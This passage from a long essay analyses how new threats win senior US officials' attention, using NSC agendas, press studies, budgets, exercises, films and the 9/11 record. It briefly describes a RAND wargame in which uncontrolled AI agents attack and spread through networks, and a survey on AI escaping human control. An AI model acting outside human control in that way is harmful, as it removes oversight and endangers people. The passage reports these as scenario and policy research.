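Keyword matching is another weakness. The Soviet Union was the most common topic of the whole period, so a routine item on Soviet trade discussed during the Berlin blockade would count as a crisis item. The program would then record one more crisis item and one fewer ordinary item, which would look like displacement even though the agenda had not changed. A meeting with eleven topics is also more likely to contain a matching word than a meeting with one, so some of the apparent stretching may only reflect meetings that were already long. Snyder repeated the analysis using only crises that involved the United States, NATO or the Soviet Union, and with a model designed for counts, and reports that the main results held, but neither check deals with false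 matches.

Counts of agenda items also don't show how much time each item got. Snyder argues that minutes would be a worse measure, since a short discussion may mean that everyone agreed. This is a fair point about how seriously presidents took a topic, but it matters less for saturation. If a president has an hour and the agenda grows from three items to four, the count rises, but the average time per item falls from twenty minutes to fifteen.

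The model explains only about 8 per cent of the variation in how many non-crisis items a meeting handled, so factors outside the model mostly decided whether such a matter reached the president. Presidents whose party held both chambers of Congress discussed about 0.4 more crisis items per meeting, but party control made no clear difference to the number of non-crisis items. An official who wanted to warn the NSC about a future danger would therefore gain little by waiting for the president's party to control Congress.

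These findings cover only formal meetings during the Cold War. The count leaves out the Tuesday lunches where Lyndon Johnson did much of his business with a few advisers, as well as Truman's first discussion of the blockade. It also omits the committees below the president, where most new threats stall. Snyder doubts that the results would hold in other countries, and applying them even to Washington in 2026 is risky because the current administration relies on a small circle.

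### Whether the press or the president moves first

Presidents' public statements are easier to collect than their secret agendas, and researchers have used them to study who draws whose attention to a foreign danger. The usual method is vector autoregression. Researchers count how often the president and the press mention a subject in each period, such as a week. They then test whether last week's press coverage helps predict this week's presidential statements, after accounting for the president's own earlier statements, and run the same test in the other direction. If coverage helps predict statements but statements don't help predict coverage, they conclude that the press leads.

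Wood and Peake (1998), in *The Dynamics of Foreign Policy Agenda Setting*, applied this method to the Soviet Union, the Arab–Israeli conflict and the war in Bosnia. They found that press attention affected presidential attention, but not the reverse. Both also depended on existing attention to the subject and on events abroad, including events in competing areas. Attention to the Arab–Israeli conflict, for example, could change because of events elsewhere, which is a second piece of evidence for displacement.

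A year later, *Who Influences Whom?* (Edwards and Wood 1999) added Congress and three domestic subjects: crime, education and health care. It kept the Soviet Union and the Arab–Israeli conflict, and used weekly figures for about ten years from 1984. The president usually reacted to the press and to world events. Presidents had more success on domestic subjects, where they sometimes directed others' attention to a major initiative, most clearly on health care.

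These results are evidence against the assumption that presidents set the foreign policy agenda because the Constitution gives them the leading role. A later article, *Presidents and the Economic Agenda*, also describes presidents as mainly responding to the press and events on the major security issues of the 1980s and 1990s. But it relies partly on Wood and Peake's work, so it adds little independent support.

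Rutledge (2009), in *Agenda Setting and Presidential Power in the United States*, tested the claim on much broader data. He used the president's policy messages, days of congressional hearings and *New York Times* stories to cover nineteen policy areas over the 216 months from 1983 to 2000. The results differ within national security.

| Policy area | President and press | President and Congress |
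|---|---|---|
| Defence | Press led | Each influenced the other |
| International affairs and foreign aid | President led | Each influenced the other |
| Foreign trade | President led | President led |
| Space, science, technology and communications | Press led | Each influenced the other |

Three institutions can influence one another in six directions, so nineteen areas give 114 tests. At the threshold Rutledge used, about eleven would look significant by chance if no institution influenced another. He reports forty, and the result for defence is among the strongest, so it is reasonable to believe that the press led on defence in those years. The link from press to president on science and technology is weaker, though it would matter more for threats that come from new machines.

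The disagreement over international affairs may come partly from the studies' different units of time and subject categories. Rutledge argues that a week is too short for most institutions to respond, and that weekly counts contain too many zeros for the method to work well. But monthly counts lose the order of events within a month, such as a newspaper reporting a massacre on a Tuesday and the president speaking about it that Friday. Rutledge's category also includes foreign aid, which a president can put in the news by sending Congress a request, while Wood and Peake chose three conflicts with many events that no president controlled.

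Even a clear result would not prove that journalists decide what presidents think about, because the method measures who spoke first, which is a poor guide to who knew or cared first. Clay's cable of March 1948 was a warning from inside the government that leaked to the press, so a count of articles and speeches would show coverage first and a presidential response later. The order would be the same if a president spent months on a secret problem and mentioned it in public only after a newspaper found out.

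Drawing on Peake's earlier work, Eshbaugh-Soha and Peake argue in *Presidential Influence Over the Systemic Agenda* that presidents are most likely to increase press coverage of subjects that have had little of it. Their own study covered civil rights, clean air and farming from 1950 to 1998, and they found some presidential influence in the short term. Few people have heard of the threat to timing signals, so a president who decided to talk about it might find it fairly easy to get it into the news. It would be harder to persuade the president to start, with no coverage to prompt it.

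### Small changes, large jumps and kurtosis

Unlike meetings and speeches, budgets show what governments did after discussing an issue. The Policy Agendas Project, which Baumgartner and Jones founded, has sorted American government activity since the Second World War into a consistent set of subjects. Its researchers adjust each category of federal spending authority for inflation, calculate how much it changed from one year to the next, and plot all the changes on a single chart.

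As Jones and Baumgartner noted when they compared budgets with their simulation, the chart has more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis. They raise each year's distance from the average to the fourth power, take the mean of the results, and divide it by the square of the variance, which is the average squared distance. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme years can greatly increase kurtosis.

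Suppose two agencies each have a fifty-year budget record. The first agency's budget rises by 10 per cent in half of the years and falls by 10 per cent in the other half. The second agency's budget stays the same for 48 years, then rises by 50 per cent in one year and falls by 50 per cent in another. Both have an average change of zero and a variance of 100, so they are equally unstable by the ordinary measure. Kurtosis, which here is the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of the variance, is 3 for a bell curve. It is 10,000 divided by 10,000, or 1, for the first agency and 250,000 divided by 10,000, or 25, for the second.

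American budgets tend to change little in most years and occasionally jump by a large amount. Moderate increases, such as steady growth of 10 per cent a year, are unusually rare. An official seeking money for a new threat should therefore expect almost nothing in most years and have a plan ready that could use a large sum at short notice.

High kurtosis doesn't prove that friction is the cause, however, because pooling different kinds of budget can also produce it. Suppose half of all programmes have changes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and the other half follow one with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The combined distribution has a kurtosis of nearly 6, even though no programme makes jumps that are unusual for it. Percentages also exaggerate changes in small programmes. An office that goes from $10 million to $40 million has grown by 300 per cent,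 but the extra $30 million is a tiny share of the Pentagon's budget.

Budget categories are too broad to track spending on most new threats. If the Energy Department moved $50 million from routine maintenance to backup clocks, its total would stay the same. The budget charts are better evidence of how government changes in general than of whether it noticed a particular danger.

Presidents' attention changes in a similar way. Rutledge describes earlier research that found mostly small and very large changes, with few in between. After the Second World War, presidents were also much more likely to take up new areas than to drop old ones. This agrees with the evidence that the NSC's agenda can expand, though a president can add a subject to a list of messages more easily than to a meeting. The research could not explain the timing of the increases.

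### The order of the annual threat assessments

Journalists and officials sometimes judge the government's priorities by the order of subjects in the annual threat assessment that the Director of National Intelligence gives Congress. The public editions from 2013 to 2019 are easy to compare because they all list global threats before turning to regions. The table gives the position of the section in which each subject appeared.

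| Year | Cyber | Terrorism | Infectious disease | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1st | 2nd, with organised crime | 7th of 8 | No heading |
| 2014 | 1st | 3rd | 9th of 10 | No heading |
| 2015 | 1st | 3rd | 8th of 8 | No heading |
| 2016 | 1st | 2nd | 8th of 8 | Within the cyber section |
| 2017 | 1st | 3rd | 9th of 9 | Within the 2nd section |
| 2018 | 1st | 3rd | 10th of 10 | Within the 5th section |
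| 2019 | 1st | 4th | 10th of 10 | Within the 6th section |

Cyber threats came first all seven times, and disease always came last or next to last. The order varied more in earlier years. Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, began with the global economic crisis in 2009 and with computer attacks in 2010. His successor, James Clapper, put terrorism first in 2011 and 2012.

US intelligence agencies published no public edition of their annual threat assessment in 2020. From 2021 to 2024 the assessments began with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and moved threats that cross borders further back. In 2021, with Covid-19 still spreading, disease came first among those cross-border threats and terrorism came near the end. The 2025 edition put drug traffickers first and Islamist extremists next, ahead of all four countries. It covered artificial intelligence and cyberattacks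 mainly in the chapters on those countries.

These positions are not a reliable measure of attention, because merging two sections or splitting one changes the rank of everything below it. Terrorism fell behind four countries in 2021 largely because the document had a new structure. Artificial intelligence seems to drop from first place in 2016 to sixth in 2019 only because it moved from the cyber section to one on new technology, where it was arguably more prominent.

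A low position does not necessarily mean a weak warning, either. The 2019 edition discussed disease in its last global section but still said that the United States would remain vulnerable to a large outbreak. Listing a threat first also does not ensure that the president will consider it. To learn whether seven years at the top of the list got cyber threats more of the president's time, researchers would need the NSC's agendas from those years. The agendas for 2013 will start to become available in 2038 under the normal 25-year rule.

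## Experiments, exercises and films: what happens when officials are shown a threat

Meeting counts and budgets show what officials took up, but seldom why. Researchers can test whether a warning itself makes a difference by randomly assigning different warnings to similar officials and comparing what they do. Cabinet secretaries don't take part in such experiments, so the best ones involve people well below them in rank.

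### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails told a story, offered expert information, or, as a control, only described the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes two of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the other about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

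The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Expert information raised this engagement by 28 per cent relative to the control group, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. If each kind of email went to a third of the offices and 10 per cent of the control group responded (an invented figure), about 243 offices would have responded to the plain description, 311 to the expert information and 326 to the stories. The 15-office difference between stories and expert information could easily be chance, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as facts.

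The choice of frame made no clear difference either. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with the ethics of AI as with competition, which is surprising if one expects a threat to get more attention when it is presented as a race with China. But China policy isn't part of a state legislator's usual work, and the frame might matter more at the NSC. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT was released, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2025) describes AI policy in that early period as still looking bipartisan.

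A click is a very distant proxy for cabinet attention. An aide may have done the clicking, which took a few seconds and displaced no other work. A cabinet secretary also has layers of staff who screen out strangers' emails. In another experiment, greater initial interest did not lead to deeper engagement. Researchers emailed legislators about childhood trauma and included local figures on its economic cost in some of the emails. According to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022), the first email with those figures had a view rate 42.6 per cent higher than one with local data but no economic figures. The figures had no effect on how many legislators clicked through to the policy brief or asked to consult the researchers.

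Who delivers a message may matter more than its content. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. Expert information from lobbyists did not change legislators' public positions, but the same information from a legislative staffer did. If this carries over to Washington, an outside expert on satellite timing signals would do better to brief someone on the NSC staff than to write to the national security adviser.

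It also helps if the recipient already works on the subject. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) showed fictional news reports to Dutch and Swiss politicians, who reacted more to negative coverage. The Dutch politicians also reacted to issues in which they specialised. A threat that nobody specialises in has no such recipient, which is another reason it needs an owner.

### What security officials read

Surveys reach more senior people than experiments do, though they rely on what people say about themselves. For the *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) tried to contact 915 officials who had held senior national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 completed the questionnaire. The table shows the share of respondents who rated each source "very important" to their work.

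| Source of information | Very important |
|---|---|
| Classified government reports | 66% |
| Newspapers | 64% |
| Professional journals | 24% |
| Blogs and internet news | 22% |
| Academic books and articles | 18% |
| Popular magazines and trade books | 14% |
| Television and radio | 10% |

Newspapers did almost as well as secret intelligence, which fits the finding that the press often took up defence issues before the president did. The result also suggests that an analyst whose report stalls inside an agency might get further if a reporter found the story, although the analyst could go to prison for helping the reporter.

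The officials preferred concrete research. Two-thirds called area studies very useful and 60 per cent said the same of contemporary case studies, against 18 per cent for quantitative analysis and 4 per cent for formal models. Asked for an example of useless research, one respondent wrote "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages." The preference for cases over models puts advocates of a new threat at a disadvantage, because they have few cases to study and often have to rely on models.

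The *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) covers a later wave of the survey, in which 291 of the 3,579 officials contacted (8 per cent) replied. About half of those who replied worked on security and the rest on trade or development. When asked to choose up to three main sources, 48 per cent picked internet news, 43 per cent printed newspapers, 36 per cent their professional network and 20 per cent academic work. The low response rate makes these figures weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

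The 2022 survey also asked officials for the three most important foreign policy issues. China came first with 74 per cent, and terrorism got 7 per cent. The questionnaire listed twelve issues, but officials could name pandemics or AI only under "other", even though Covid-19 was still killing people and ChatGPT came out while the survey was open. Researchers would learn more about when officials start thinking of a new threat by asking an open-ended question.

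### Numbers, caution and overconfidence

The wording of a warning can affect how an official responds to it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave fictional proposals to 407 officials on two advanced military courses, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel. Some read estimates in words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent numbers, such as 65 per cent. All of them then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

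One group of 199 officials considered only a hostage rescue with middling odds. Numbers lowered their average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also considered a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Across all their scenarios, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, but the drop was 0.92 points for the middling-odds version of the hostage rescue. The effect therefore looks solid for that version but doubtful for the other scenarios.

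These scenarios don't show that an analyst should keep numbers out of a warning, because the cautious choice in them was to leave the hostages where they were for now. With the timing signals, by contrast, an official who asks for more information has assigned someone to look into the threat, and a stranger's warning rarely gets that far. Numbers might help the threat onto the agenda and then delay the funding.

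Officials also trust their own judgement too much. In Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. They tended to err towards believing false statements, which counts against the common view that officials neglect new threats because they refuse to believe in them.

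The study doesn't settle the matter, because the officials were shown every statement in the questionnaire, whereas most warnings never reach them. The percentages also depend on how many of the statements were true. If only one in fifty real-world warnings comes true, far fewer than 32 per cent of those that officials dismiss will prove correct, and their readiness to believe false claims becomes a bigger problem. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, so it is at least easier to fix than a shortage of time.

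*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey, asked 111 practitioners about advanced AI between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent had worked in the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Among those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents also said that no institutional mechanism exists to act on a sign that humans are losing control.

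These numbers are very high, but 93 per cent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which presumably made them more likely to be concerned. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The answers are good evidence that many people who work on the subject are worried and that worry alone has not produced a plan, but they are little evidence of how much time a secretary of defence spends on it. In their written answers, respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

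### Exercises: who played and what followed

An exercise gives officials more time with a threat than an email or questionnaire does. In the early 1990s, RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, developed a format called "The Day After". Players face a future crisis that gets worse, then return to the present and consider what the government should do beforehand.

RAND ran a version about cyberspace for the Pentagon in the first half of 1995, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. In the scenario, a crisis with Iran in the Persian Gulf comes with computer attacks on the United States and its allies. According to Molander, Riddile and Wilson's *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996), the players had trouble working out who was attacking, or even whether an attack was under way, and thought the government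 badly needed somebody in charge of the problem.

In July 1996 President Clinton created a commission on protecting critical infrastructure. The game may have contributed, since it had put the problem to some of the people who would have to deal with it. But a truck bomb had destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, and a presidential directive that June ordered a review of how vulnerable the country's infrastructure was to terrorism. The commission would probably have existed without the game, though perhaps with less interest in computers. (Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise two years later, was a different kind of test, because its attackers broke into real Pentagon networks.)

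Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22–23 June 2001, had better-known players. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, the former CIA director James Woolsey played his old role, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in three states, and the government had only about 12 million doses of vaccine. Within two simulated weeks the disease had spread to 25 states and the players had run out of good options. They learned how little they knew about the disease and how quickly federal and state officials would clash over quarantine.

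The designers had assumed that each early case would infect ten other people. Later that year, Gani and Leach estimated in *Nature*, using data from historical outbreaks, that the figure was four to six. If each case infects ten people, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 125 if each infects five. The players learned real lessons about quarantine law, but the epidemic in the exercise probably spread much too fast.

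The organisers of Dark Winter briefed members of Congress that summer, and Vice President Dick Cheney on 20 September 2001. By the end of the year the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed are a far more obvious cause of that order than Dark Winter, which often gets the credit. The exercise changed very little in the eleven weeks before the attacks, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise took place. Dark Winter more likely supplied a ready description of the danger, and people to explain it, when a policy window opened for other reasons.

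Crimson Contagion, an exercise the US health department ran from January to August 2019, is harder to reconcile with the view that exercises work. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. Most players were the people who would run a response rather than cabinet secretaries. In the scenario, a new flu virus arrives from China, infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. The department's draft report in October described confusion over who was in charge, too little money, and shortages of supplies that the country could not quickly make. The *New York Times* published the findings in March 2020, when hospitals were already running short of masks.

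The exercise had found the right problems, but a draft report gave nobody outside the health department a reason to spend time or money on them. In the few months between the report and the pandemic, officials could have decided who would lead, but they could not have rebuilt an industry.

RAND has since revived its format for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee for two hours. They first face a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

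As in 1995, the players kept asking who had done it. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first hour might make the right response impossible. Some players looked for measures that made sense either way, such as isolating compromised data centres. They also noted that the government had no plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

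Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and one run had a single official among twelve players. The organisers also looked for people with an interest in AI. Girven counts 52 runs of RAND's AGI games by October 2025, across nine scenarios, and RAND has since put the number in the hundreds. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in the same spring. The office serves the prime minister, so the exercise got closer to the senior agenda than most AI games do. It is hard to find a decision that came out of any of these games. Smith and colleagues list the capabilities and plans that players wanted, but name no agency that has agreed to supply them.

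RAND's designers do not expect the games to win early action. They think the United States is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and more likely to respond to one crisis after another. On this view, a game has a modest and probably realistic aim. It succeeds if somebody remembers the plan when the crisis comes, as may have happened with Dark Winter.

Exercises are limited as evidence about how threats win attention, because the organisers guarantee that attention. The players have nothing else to do for two hours, and they know that the danger in the scenario will turn out to be real. Officials who receive an analyst's warning have other work to do and don't know whether the warning is right. Designers could make exercises more realistic by giving the players six urgent items, including an early warning about AI, and letting some of the warnings prove false.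 They could then see how often the players got to the AI warning at all.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. They report that races between AI developers were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial, but they rely on the experience of the people who ran the games, who are not neutral observers. Players may reach such conclusions because the conclusions are true or because the rules reward players for reaching them.

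### Presidents at the cinema

Four presidents are said to have acted on a threat after meeting it in a film or a book.

| President | Film or book | Action that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | *WarGames*, seen in June 1983 | Directive on computer security, September 1984 |
| Clinton | *The Cobra Event*, read by early 1998 | Measures against biological terrorism, May 1998 |
| George W. Bush | *The Great Influenza*, read in August 2005 | National pandemic plan, November 2005 |
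| Biden | *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, seen in summer 2023 | Executive order on AI, October 2023 |

The Reagan story is the best documented. In *WarGames* a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months later, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a national policy for protecting government computers and telecommunications.

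Specialists had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned in a 1967 paper that people could break into computers that many users shared, and he led a Pentagon study that reached similar conclusions in 1970. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* wanted to know whether their plot was plausible, they asked Ware, who told them it was. The film therefore gave the president a warning that Ware's study had given the Pentagon thirteen years earlier. Personal access also played a part, because one of the writers came from a family that was friendly with the Reagans.

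Reagan might have signed a similar directive without the film. President Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, which NSDD-145 replaced, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1984, two months before Reagan signed the directive, American technicians found Soviet bugs inside typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow. In Kaplan's account, the film led the president to ask a question in front of his advisers, which a named general had to answer, and the answer gave officials who already cared about the problem permission to work on it. This plausibly explains why the work began, but it explains the result less well.

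The film may have helped get computer security to the president, but it didn't settle which agency should be responsible for it. The directive made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for the security of these systems. It also covered sensitive unclassified information, which the White House defined very broadly in 1986. Civil liberties groups, database companies and Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers. Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put the National Bureau of Standards in charge of most unclassified federal systems, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with a narrower directive.

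The evidence that *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about an engineered virus in New York, changed policy is weaker. The book impressed Clinton, who asked experts whether such an attack was possible. He met scientists in April 1998 and in May announced a plan to stockpile medicines and vaccines. But a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme the same year, and Congress had passed a law in 1996 to help cities prepare for such attacks. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city. The novel probably made Clinton more interested in a subject his government was already working on.

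The story about Bush rests heavily on the recollection of Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser. She said in 2020 that he had come back from his summer holiday with John Barry's history of the 1918 flu and wanted a national strategy. She was an eyewitness, but she told the story fifteen years later, during a pandemic, when it made the administration look far-sighted. A bird flu virus had killed about sixty people in Asia by late 2005, and the health department had published a draft pandemic plan a year before Bush read the book. The book could have affected the speed or size of the plan, but the work had already begun.

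Biden's case is the weakest. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him and told the Associated Press about it on the day Biden signed the order. The film's villain is an AI that nobody controls. Reed's remark began "If he hadn't already been concerned", and he said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. On 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was developing an executive order. Officials can't draft such an order in nine days, so most of the impetus must have come from elsewhere.

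These four stories are remembered because something happened afterwards. The Reagans watched several hundred films during his presidency, and nobody has counted the dangers he saw on screen and never mentioned again. Vivid stories can also fail to persuade. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters to the public from imaginary people living with climate change. Support for climate policy was 0.01 to 0.05 points lower on a seven-point scale after the letters than after a factual report, a difference well within chance. A letter is less powerful than a Hollywood film, and the public may react differently from a president, but the result is a reason to doubt that vividness is enough by itself.

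None of this evidence, from the emails to the films, shows that a new threat took senior officials' time away from an old one. The legislators' offices spent only a few seconds, and the players in the exercises had cleared their diaries. The presidents were off duty, at Camp David or on holiday, which may be why a film or a book can sometimes succeed where a memorandum fails. A film or book doesn't have to get past the chair who sets the agenda, and a president who returns to work with a question can add it himself.

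## Terrorism before September 2001

Reports about al-Qaeda reached the president through official channels years before the group attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Bill Clinton received daily reports on where Osama bin Laden might be, and George W. Bush heard about him repeatedly in his first months in office. It is harder to say what this awareness led to. The fullest record comes from the 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry that Congress and Bush created in November 2002. Its members interviewed both presidents and used National Security Council papers that would normally have stayed closed for decades.

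### From the embassy bombings to the millennium

In early 1998 Clinton's staff drafted a directive that created a national coordinator for counterterrorism at the White House, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 8*. Under the directive, the coordinator would be a full member of the principals' or deputies' meetings when they discussed terrorism. The job went to Richard Clarke, whose office also handled computer security. Many officials still thought of terrorists as agents of hostile states or as domestic criminals, according to the Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, but al-Qaeda fit neither description.

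On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. President Clinton fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan that month. His decisions that month largely defined American policy on al-Qaeda until September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004). He made them while his opponents were trying to impeach him, and over the following months he also prepared for a possible war with Serbia and ordered air strikes on Iraq. The Commission judged the effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s "orders of magnitude larger" than the effort against al-Qaeda, which had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001.

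On 4 December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote to his senior staff that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted them to spare no people or money. The memo had little effect, and only a few people received it. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied to the CIA, while CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and Tenet meant everyone else. Tenet could direct the other intelligence agencies but didn't control their budgets, so he couldn't make them drop other work.

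A year later, terrorism took up much of senior officials' agenda for about a month. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) describes what happened. On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence overheard an associate of bin Laden say that the time for training was over, and police arrested 16 people who were planning to bomb hotels and holy sites. The CIA warned that more attacks were probably coming at the millennium, and the principals met on the night of 8 December. On 14 December customs officers in Washington state found explosives in the car of Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. Clarke's interagency committee, the Counterterrorism Security Group, met every day, and Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, recalled that the principals met constantly.

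These meetings improved the flow of information. The FBI normally told the NSC very little about its cases, but during the alert its officials briefed the principals in person. Berger said the officials found it hard to withhold information from a cabinet-rank group. After the alert ended, the FBI again told the NSC little.

It is less clear that the meetings stopped an attack. Jordanian police had broken up the first plot before Washington mobilised. The customs inspector who singled out Ressam credited her training and experience, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that the national alert apparently played no part. On 3 January 2000 al-Qaeda tried to blow up the American warship USS *The Sullivans* in the port of Aden, Yemen, but its boat sank under the weight of the explosives, and American officials did not find out at the time. That same week the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf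 al-Hazmi to a meeting in Malaysia, told Berger and the FBI director about it, and then lost the men in Bangkok. The two men landed in Los Angeles on 15 January and, twenty months later, helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The alert also strained the CIA's bin Laden unit, which spent 140 per cent of its allocation. The unit's head thought his overworked staff may have let up afterwards. In March 2000 the principals agreed to give the CIA more money, crack down on terrorist organisations in the United States and tighten the borders. The CIA then argued with Clarke for weeks about whether the money should be new or come from its existing budget, and got a modest supplement. The border measures depended on underfunded agencies and on congressional committees that listened more to interest groups, and had hardly begun by September 2001. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and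 his colleagues that friction increases at later stages of the policy process.

### The attack on the *Cole*

On 12 October 2000, al-Qaeda attacked another American warship in Aden, the USS *Cole*, and killed 17 sailors. The bombing was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but neither Clinton nor Bush responded with force before September 2001.

One reason is that officials hadn't agreed on who had to decide whether al-Qaeda was responsible. In December the CIA told the principals of its "preliminary judgment" that al-Qaeda had supported the attack. Clinton and Berger later said they couldn't go to war on a preliminary judgment and were waiting for a firm one. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission he was surprised to hear this. He thought his job was to present the evidence, which hardly changed after the first weeks, and that the principals had to decide whether it was good enough.

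They also lacked an option that anyone wanted to use. General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had as many as 13 plans for strikes and recommended none of them. Military leaders doubted it was worth firing expensive missiles at what they called "jungle gyms" in training camps. Clarke thought Clinton's advisers had little interest in a strike in their last weeks in office and cared more about a peace agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. By the time Bush's team arrived, Paul Wolfowitz, the new deputy secretary of defence, considered the attack "stale".

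### One principals' meeting out of 33

Clinton remembered telling Bush in December 2000 that bin Laden would be his biggest threat by far, but Bush remembered hearing more about North Korea and the Middle East. The dispute over the election had halved the usual transition, and Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, spent much of it staffing and organising the NSC. She kept Clarke and his whole team, which was unusual, but required his committee to report through the deputies, as other committees did. Under Berger, Clarke had in effect sat as a principal. Clarke thought he could no longer get quick decisions, though one of his staff saw no practical change.

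Rice asked her senior staff to suggest major policy reviews, and on 25 January, five days after the inauguration, Clarke wrote that "we urgently need" a review of al-Qaeda by the principals. He wanted them to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a modest one that alarmists had exaggerated. He also wanted decisions on helping Uzbekistan and the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force fighting the Taliban government that sheltered bin Laden. Rice didn't reply directly, and the principals met about al-Qaeda 222 days after Clarke's request.

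| Date in 2001 | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Deputies, informally | No decision on Clarke's proposals, but Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, apparently concluded that the president should issue a directive |
| 30 April | Deputies | Support for covert aid to Uzbekistan, no major commitment to the Northern Alliance |
| 29 June | Deputies | More work on options for the Taliban and Pakistan |
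| 1 August | Deputies | Agreement that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden with an armed drone, but not on who would pay or fire |
| 4 September | Principals | Approval of the draft directive, and a decision that the armed drone was needed but not ready |
| 10 September | Deputies | A three-stage plan to put pressure on the Taliban and perhaps overthrow them |

In the same period the principals held 32 meetings on other subjects, about one a week, according to a note in the 9/11 Commission's report. The subjects included Iraq and the wider Persian Gulf, the Middle East peace process, Russia and Sudan, but the note doesn't break down the total by subject. Al-Qaeda was the subject of one of the 33 meetings held in all.

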